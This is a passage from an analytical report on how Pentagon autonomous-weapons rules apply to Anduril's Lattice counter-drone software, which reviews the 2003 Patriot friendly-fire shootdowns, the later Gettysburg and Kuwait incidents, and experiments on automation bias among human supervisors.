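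In the first arrangement, Lattice labels the quadcopter hostile and recommends an interceptor, but nothing launches until the operator accepts. This makes the weapon semi-autonomous. The directive defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, which Lattice does here, but it allows the software in a semi-autonomous weapon to do this if the operator keeps control of the decision to select. A countdown that automatically approved the request after ten seconds without a response would take that control away and make the weapon autonomous, even if the button on the operator's screen looked the same.

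If an operator approves a single track that represents an estimated 8 to 12 drones, the drones probably still count as a specific target group, since the directive doesn't require an exact count. But the operator couldn't tell from the estimate whether a friendly drone had strayed into the formation.

The interceptors may also have to find the group again after launch. The directive accepts homing munitions that lock on in flight as semi-autonomous if they rely on procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Suppose the seeker covers a circle 300 metres across, and a friendly drone is flying 100 metres from the group. The crew would be following such a procedure if they waited for the friendly drone to leave before firing, rather than relying on the seeker to pick the right targets.

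In the third arrangement, the operator has a veto. The definition requires that she be able to end an engagement, so if she can object only before launch, officials would have to decide whether a few seconds' warning is enough. The exemption from senior review is also narrower than the rule in the table. It covers weapons that intercept attempted time-critical or saturation *attacks*, and a drone that enters the zone may not be attacking anything. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes fears that some recent flights over American bases were foreign surveillance. A rule to destroy every intruder automatically would apply to surveillance drones too, and on a strict reading that use falls outside the exemption. Defending an unattended depot also falls outside it, because the installation must have people on it.

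A jammer could follow the same rule more easily. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel doesn't require an attack, many drones or even a supervising operator. The base might therefore be free to jam every intruder automatically but still need senior approval or a narrower rule to shoot them all down.

Suppose an Army unit takes the interceptors forward and sets the zone over enemy ground. The software, the settings and the veto are unchanged, but the weapon is no longer defending an installation, so the three officials have to review and approve it. They could still approve it, because a commander's decision to deploy the weapon can count as the required human judgment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). If jamming then cut off the operator, the weapon would no longer be supervised, but it would have needed the review even with the operator connected.

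The table makes the boundary between the third and fourth arrangements look clearer than it is. The exemption is for "local defense", but the directive sets no distance limit. A commander could move the edge of the zone from 2 kilometres to 30, to catch drones as they take off, and still call it defence. The unit could also describe its forward interceptors as escorts for its reconnaissance drones and claim the looser exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles.

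### When one system has several modes

A base may well want its crew to approve each engagement on a quiet night but only veto engagements when a swarm arrives. The directive counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous, even if the crew only ever uses the approval mode. The weapon then can't use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so it has to qualify for another exemption or go through senior review.

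What counts as a mode, though, depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius attack drones could plausibly count as autonomous weapons because, when linked through Lattice, they can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate as a swarm. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. The drone is semi-autonomous and exempt if the military intends to use it only in this way, but autonomous if the military also intends to use an automatic mode.

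Outsiders can rarely verify such an intention. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator carries out the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. After a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya without a data link to an operator, some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. Examining the drone's capabilities wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about how it was used.

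A military service that is unsure how to classify one of its weapons can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a body of Pentagon officials that the 2023 version of the directive created. The group's advice could settle many of these borderline cases, but only if someone in the service notices that the classification is unclear and asks.

### What writers mean by "on the loop"

The common labels do not reliably show which category a system falls into. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed Altius as having an "operator on the loop", but the company's chief executive describes an operator who must consent to each attack, which is a human in the loop. Gerald Mako likewise calls Lattice on the Fury "human-on-the-loop", although the software he describes only proposes actions.

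A reader who relied on the label would put both systems in the third or fourth row of the table, but the descriptions fit the first or second.

Part of the confusion probably arises because the phrase suggests one person watching over many machines, which describes that person's workload but not who selects the targets. Just Security also warns that defence companies will often choose whatever terms win contracts. A company has reasons to use both terms, since "on the loop" suggests speed to a military buyer and "in the loop" reassures the public.

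Official language can also overstate human control. The Pentagon's assurance in June that a human is always in the loop covers only "critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If switching on a defensive zone counts as the critical decision, a system that then picks its own targets would fit that assurance.

### Is Lattice a weapon system by itself?

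All four arrangements include an interceptor. Without one, Lattice is a program that draws maps and sends messages, and the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive relies on the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system". The dictionary has long described one as a combination of one or more weapons with the related equipment, people and services needed to make it self-sufficient. By that definition, Lattice isn't covered on its own, but it becomes part of a covered system when it is connected to a radar and an interceptor.

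The rest of the directive supports this reading. It requires tests of software as well as hardware and sets rules for the operator's display, and a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms may require a new review. It also defines an operator as a person. If a Lattice program selects a drone and sends an interceptor after it, no operator has selected the target, so the combination is autonomous, even though the interceptor alone only pursues the target it is given.

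In July 2026, *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that this coverage isn't enough. According to the paper, officials still picture an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile that does the damage, while the software that commands it increasingly combines the sensor data, assigns the targets and determines when to strike. Checking only the drone would then miss the software, where the decision happens. CSIS would extend the definition to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one".

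CSIS names Lattice as an example of such software but describes it as solving the problem only for Anduril's own drones. That is hard to reconcile with September's Falcon Peak exercise, in which other companies had to connect to Lattice. This wider use strengthens the main argument, because a mistake in software that many companies' weapons share can affect all of them. Much of the case is a forecast, however. CSIS expects this layer to select and engage targets without a human in the loop "soon", but doesn't show that Lattice does so now. It also wants the military to own such software, connect it to every approved drone and begin experimenting with more autonomy in exercises.

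The directive already covers software that commands a weapon, so the more serious gap may be in who has to request the review. For example, the Marine Corps could buy an interceptor and document it as semi-autonomous. A year later, an update to Lattice, which the Corps gets through an Army contract, could add a mode that assigns targets automatically. The directive requires a review when a modification makes a weapon autonomous, unless an exemption applies, but it doesn't specify whether the owner of the software or the owner of the interceptor must request it. It also doesn't specify whether an update that reaches 12 kinds of weapon requires one review or 12.

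Just Security partly agrees with CSIS's diagnosis. Its narrower update would also cover networks and AI agents, but within the present categories. Its reason for keeping the basic terms is largely practical: companies, Congress and the armed forces need a shared vocabulary. It argues that changing the terms again could make it harder to settle disputes like the one in February between the Pentagon and Anthropic over using the AI company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

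Depending on its wording, a wide definition could also delay fixes to software that isn't a weapon. After proposing its definition, CSIS says the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much wider than the definition itself. The filter that removes birds from the radar picture can lead to a kill if it lets the wrong object through. So can a program that keeps the flight schedule, if it leaves out a friendly helicopter, though neither program selects or engages anything. If every program of this kind had to go through realistic trials against an adaptive enemy and two rounds of senior approval, useful corrections would take longer to reach operators, and the three officials would have less time for actual weapons.

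CSIS's proposed definition avoids most of this because it requires the software both to select and to engage targets. But it would leave out software that recommends a target to a hurried operator, which can do nearly as much harm when it is wrong. Senator Ruben Gallego asked in a letter of 12 June how the revised directive would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from AI decision aids, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

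A narrower amendment could address both problems. Software that can send a target to a weapon without a person choosing it would count as part of that weapon, and one named office would be responsible for the two together. Software that only makes recommendations would stay out of senior review, but the services would have to test how often its recommendations are wrong. This amendment is closer to Just Security's approach, though it would close the gap that worries CSIS.

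Whether a counter-drone system counts as a weapon already affects how quickly officials review it. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's September memo calls for lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and exempts passive sensors and other non-weapons from extensive review. Lattice takes in data from sensors and sends orders to weapons, so it could plausibly fit either category. If officials treat it as a non-weapon, the software that recommends or assigns targets could get less legal scrutiny than the interceptor that receives the order.

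A corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, instructs the services to send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force chose Lattice as its common software, so it has an interest in getting Lattice into use. The adviser forwards the reviews and doesn't decide them, but the memo also puts pressure on officials to act quickly. They must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", Vincent reports.

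### What is public about the reviews

The Pentagon could settle some of these questions by publishing how it has classified the weapons that Lattice commands. But in September 2023, a spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review process "with regard to any particular weapon system", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A month earlier, a senior official had said that the review process under the updated directive had started, but indicated that the details were classified.

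Later accounts describe the same silence. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reports that a spokeswoman would not say whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing such weapons. In June, DefenseScoop still called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

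None of these statements names an Anduril weapon. They are consistent with an approval, a review in progress, a refusal, a waiver or a decision that no review was necessary. For Anvil and Roadrunner, an exemption seems the most likely explanation, because the public accounts describe a person ordering each attack. But this inference rests on a Marine Corps article and a company demonstration, and neither shows whether the weapon also has an automatic mode.

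Congress should know more, because an annual report to its defence committees must list the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved, exempted by waiver, placed under review or not approved, with dates, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the law allows it to be unclassified with a classified annex. The Pentagon must also give notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to the same summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

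A weapon that is exempt under the directive needs neither an approval nor a waiver, so it may not appear on any of those lists. A base could therefore run Lattice with an automatic defensive mode and comply fully with the directive without this use appearing in the annual report. The written explanation of why the weapon is exempt would be the most useful record, but the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish it.

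## What went wrong in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and has it recurred?

Letting Lattice defend a base automatically would have a precedent in the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In the first two weeks of the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. These events predate Anduril, but the inquiries into them show how software, crews and orders can combine to produce fratricide (an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake) in more detail than any public account of Lattice.

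### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, where the crew watches the tracks. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in air and missile defence, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop. In automatic mode the human is on the loop, which means Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

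Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and a commander in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace. Hawley mainly criticizes its automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew could influence an engagement.

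When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the Gulf War of 1991 because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step. Hawley believes the experience made the Army complacent. He drafted a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automation in air defence, so he has a stake in being right, but he says a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later remarked that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

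In Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. These details come from the public summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success.

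### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

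The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. It sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. According to FlightGlobal, the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, and the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. That success probably strengthened the crew's trust in the system.

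Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and its failure to answer the IFF query. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the threat from Iraq.

Both the Tornado and the Patriot battery had IFF problems. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that might not have shown in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes might not have helped if the Tornado's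 IFF had lost power completely, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was working on its own, not that the software fired by itself. With a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

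The Patriot crew could have prevented the shootdown by waiting. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, and the Army had trained its crews to engage early. Headquarters had better information but no direct link to the battery. The Tornado's crew could have followed a procedure for aircraft without IFF if they had known theirs had failed.

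The American inquiry put more weight on the aircraft. According to a Pentagon news report, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it named the rules themselves as one of eight contributory factors. The British finding is more worrying for other supervised weapons because it means a crew can follow its rules exactly and still shoot down an ally.

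### An F-16 that fired on a Patriot

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. A lock normally triggers a cockpit warning because a missile may follow. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy's and fired at it. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* reports that the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* mentions only a radar.

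IFF couldn't have helped the F-16 pilot identify the radar, because it identifies aircraft to people on the ground. The Defense Science Board's summary covers the case in one sentence, which leaves out how much time the pilot had and the state of communications. The pilot decided to fire, but there would have been little reason to lock on to the F-16 if Patriot had identified it correctly.

*Machine Failing* reports that pilots disliked flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. In his last email home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, described avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns (UPI, 2003).

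### An F/A-18 and an order to get ready

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed White near Karbala as he was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had already put the launchers on standby while keeping batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look and made a launcher ready.

Hawley gives the fullest account of what happened next. The system reported a ballistic missile, but the track was false, caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars close to one another could create these "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But he didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and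 the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the nonexistent missile and found White's jet instead.

If this account is right, nobody chose to attack the F/A-18 or knowingly gave an order to fire, but because of the safeguard, an order about readiness also functioned as approval to fire.

The official account explains much less than Hawley's. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, took more than 20 months to publish its findings. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the published summary says that two batteries mistook the jet for an incoming missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures, but it doesn't explain why. That differs slightly from Hawley's account of firing at a false track and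 hitting a jet. For the launcher order, however, Hawley relies on his own knowledge of the case.

None of these accounts says how much time was available or whether White's IFF was working. A working IFF might not have saved him, since the crews were looking at a false track that matched no real aircraft. The battery crews could have warned the tactical director that they were in automatic mode. The director could have withheld the order or ended the engagement after launch, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he hadn't ended it. Hawley considers that criticism hindsight. To end the engagement in time, the director would have had to realise that the track was false while the interceptor was in the air.

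### A small error rate and 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign that the Defense Science Board studied. Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,500 sorties. Even a risk that small on each flight adds up over that many flights.

If each of *n* flights has the same independent chance *p* of a mistaken shootdown, the chance of at least one is:

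P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 41,000 flights carried a one-in-100,000 risk of a mistaken shot, the chance of at least one such shot would be 34%. Keeping that chance down to 5% would require a risk of about one in 800,000 per flight. Exposure was greater than the number of flights suggests, because one aircraft could pass several of the roughly 60 Patriot units. The board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions. Even with one million observations and a one-in-a-million risk each time, the chance of at least one mistaken shot would be 63%.

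In practice, errors aren't independent. An aircraft with a broken transponder is at risk from every battery it passes, while most aircraft are at almost no risk. This clustering makes the total number of shootdowns harder to predict but doesn't lower the average.

Crews should trust an alarm less when friendly flights far outnumber missiles, and there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each of the nine ballistic missiles. If the software recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would be about friendly aircraft, even though it classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

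Patriot's record per engagement was also poor. It engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were fratricides. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, but it counts the F-16, which Patriot never fired at.

### What caused the shootdowns, and what changed

Some of the software's faults were known before the war. *Machine Failing* quotes the autonomy researcher Paul Scharre as writing that operational tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in training. Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

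*Machine Failing* traces these faults to how the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, developed the system. They worked in a fixed sequence from requirements to design to testing, so soldiers tried the software only when it was too late to change much.

Patriot's procedures were poorly suited to the war. The board describes the system's operation as largely automatic, which would make sense in a heavy missile attack but not when there were nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights.

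Inadequate training made the problem worse. The Ministry of Defence calls the Tornado battery's crew "fully trained", but the crew had practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills". Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whichever mode is selected.

Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships also lacked the links to share and match their tracks, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone", in the board's words. Officials tended to assume that the systems were sharing and matching tracks.

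Sources disagree about which of these factors mattered most. *Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, since they had so little time and information. This seems right for the F/A-18. The British finding about waiting suggests otherwise for the Tornado, because a crew that had practised on false alarms might have held its fire for a few more seconds.

The quickest change was to engagement authority. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The units didn't fire again in the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out whether approval would have arrived in time. Hawley thinks it often wouldn't. Similar limits were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

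The RAF's commander recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Army added oversight to Patriot's chain of decisions, adjusted the software and displays, and taught crews to question the system's labels. But Hawley reports that the Army didn't substantially lengthen training or keep operators in the job long enough to become experts. Similar mistakes still happened in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

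The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that they need it against aircraft, but he would keep the automatic mode because, he argues, people who supervise too closely would be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Two decades later, a similar mistake occurred with a better-connected system. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

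The Houthis, the Yemeni movement the carrier group was fighting, had fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships that night. The *Gettysburg*'s crew identified the first jet as one of those missiles. The two jets were labeled "unknown" rather than "friendly", and people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Most of the sources that could have corrected this were unreliable. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had intermittent faults, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that a radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

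The investigation found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and his team couldn't help him recover. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop. The two launches came about a minute apart, so even a prompt order might have prevented only the attack on the second jet.

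The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The summary doesn't mention the equipment, but officers told reporters, including TWZ's, that the IFF problem affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives and removed the captain, but it evidently didn't regard the shootdown as purely a failure of people.

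The *Vincennes* was also using Aegis when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The *Gettysburg* case most resembles the Tornado case. In both, a crew under threat of missile attack got no useful IFF reply from a returning jet and fired on it. Human approval didn't prevent the *Gettysburg* shootdown, because the person who gave it had the same mistaken picture of the situation as everyone around him.

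### Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and reports that Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists all three as friendly-fire losses.

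Press reports of the preliminary findings suggest that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles, one at each jet, according to Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait*. The American military hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, the case doesn't repeat 2003, although the phrase "air defences" suggests missiles fired from the ground, perhaps by Patriots. A pilot made the mistake, so the case shows that fratricide still happens in a crowded sky but isn't evidence about automatic engagement.

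### How far the comparison with Lattice goes

Neither the accounts of the *Gettysburg* investigation, which name Aegis, nor the reports from Kuwait mention Lattice. There is therefore no evidence that Lattice contributed to either case, but we can't infer much about its safety without knowing how often units have used it to fire near friendly aircraft.

The F/A-18 case applies most directly to Lattice, because its operators can also control connected machines by changing their settings. Suppose a base keeps its interceptors on standby while the software assigns targets automatically. Changing the setting to "ready" could then launch one, as the tactical director's order did. A base could avoid this by using separate controls for readiness and permission to fire, and by displaying the current mode next to both.

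Operators of counter-drone systems may also have less time than Patriot's crews. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, twice as long as the operator in the earlier air base example had for a single drone. IFF would also help less, because small drones usually carry no military transponder, whoever owns them, so a missing reply isn't the reason for suspicion that it would be with a fighter.

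Lattice can give operators better evidence than the Patriot crew had. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a radar symbol and an unanswered identification query, whereas a base with Lattice may also have images from a camera or from the interceptor itself. A clear image would have shown at once that the Tornado wasn't a missile. Images help less in fog, at long range, or in a dense attack, when nobody has time to look at them.

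Lattice's sensor fusion also addresses the isolation that the Defense Science Board complained about. The *Gettysburg* had such connections, but its crew still made a mistake, partly because they believed the connections were working. A crew that wrongly believes it has the full picture may read a missing "friendly" label as evidence of an enemy, and has less reason to be careful than a crew that knows it is isolated. It would therefore matter a great deal whether a Lattice display shows lost sensors and links as well as the remaining tracks.

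Anduril's approach to software development may also help. *Machine Failing* argues that early and repeated feedback from soldiers makes accidents less likely, and Anduril says it can connect a new sensor or weapon within hours. A company that can change its software this quickly could have narrowed Patriot's missile criteria before the second week of the war. But Hawley argues that crews must learn from experience when to trust a system, and each update can make some of that experience outdated.

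## Does a human supervisor catch the software's mistakes?

The Patriot crews could have held their fire, but they believed what was on the screen. Psychologists who study such failures distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. An operator makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the software gave no warning, for instance if Lattice discards a quadcopter as a bird and she doesn't notice it on the camera. She makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong warning or recommendation, such as by approving a shot at a helicopter that the software has mislabelled as hostile.

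Complacency, or checking the automation too little because it has worked well so far, makes both errors more likely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who knew better than most drivers what the company's Autopilot couldn't do. He tested it in 2016 and admitted that he had driven past his exits while busy with emails and calls.

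Reliable automation also leaves people out of practice. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed measurements on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. Confusing alerts made the situation worse. The crew stalled the aircraft, a mistake the automation normally prevented, and it crashed into the Atlantic. An operator who spends a year approving correct labels gets similarly little practice at identifying aircraft herself, and she will need that skill when the software fails. Breaking Defense reports that Hawley, the Army psychologist, calls this the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation.

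### Eighty students and a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

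Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it missed, while students without an aid overlooked only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%.

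The aid still improved the students' overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. They got 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and 6 fewer on the 12 where the aid failed. If a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. At an air base, shooting down a helicopter could easily be 100 times worse than missing a small drone, though an operator without any software would miss far more than these students did.

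Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other fire indicators. Afterwards, the pilots said that the computer's message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots tended to "remember" supporting evidence that had never been there. An operator may therefore honestly report that she checked a track when she didn't.

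### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official quoted earlier, and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024). Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds per picture to say whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on features such as tail shape. In most trials, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

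People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But these rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing.

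In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured automation bias only in the easier trials, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate for both.

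This is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores didn't remove the gap, but five pictures measure skill only roughly. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference.

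The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean that operators ignore good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed, and so didn't reject anything. The paper says the figure covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but it includes 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials with any AI advice (236 cadets, five trials each, 44% with an AI).

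### From students to air-defence crews

The students and civilians had little at stake, which probably made them less careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others, all of which used experts on tasks in their field. When studies of experts doing their real work did find the bias, it was much weaker. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers earn more by hurrying. But the pilots who shut down their engines were experts too, so expertise doesn't guarantee that people will check.

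In another respect, the aircraft surveys may make supervision look too easy. The AI's advice was wrong in half of the trials, but a useful counter-drone system would be wrong far less often, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The West Point experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because nobody had the chance to notice something the AI had missed.

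The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a Lattice operator would perform. An operator would watch moving tracks for hours, perhaps while tired or afraid, and none of these experiments included those conditions. But the experiments do show that people can follow wrong advice even when they have the correct information in front of them and know the adviser is fallible.

Military practice affects how much people check the software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which have similar automatic functions. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its crews learned to trust the system. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each track, which they could still do by hand when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the identification equipment might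 be faulty. But it also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew "must assume that the contact is an enemy", a rule that favoured firing even when sailors had learned to doubt their equipment.

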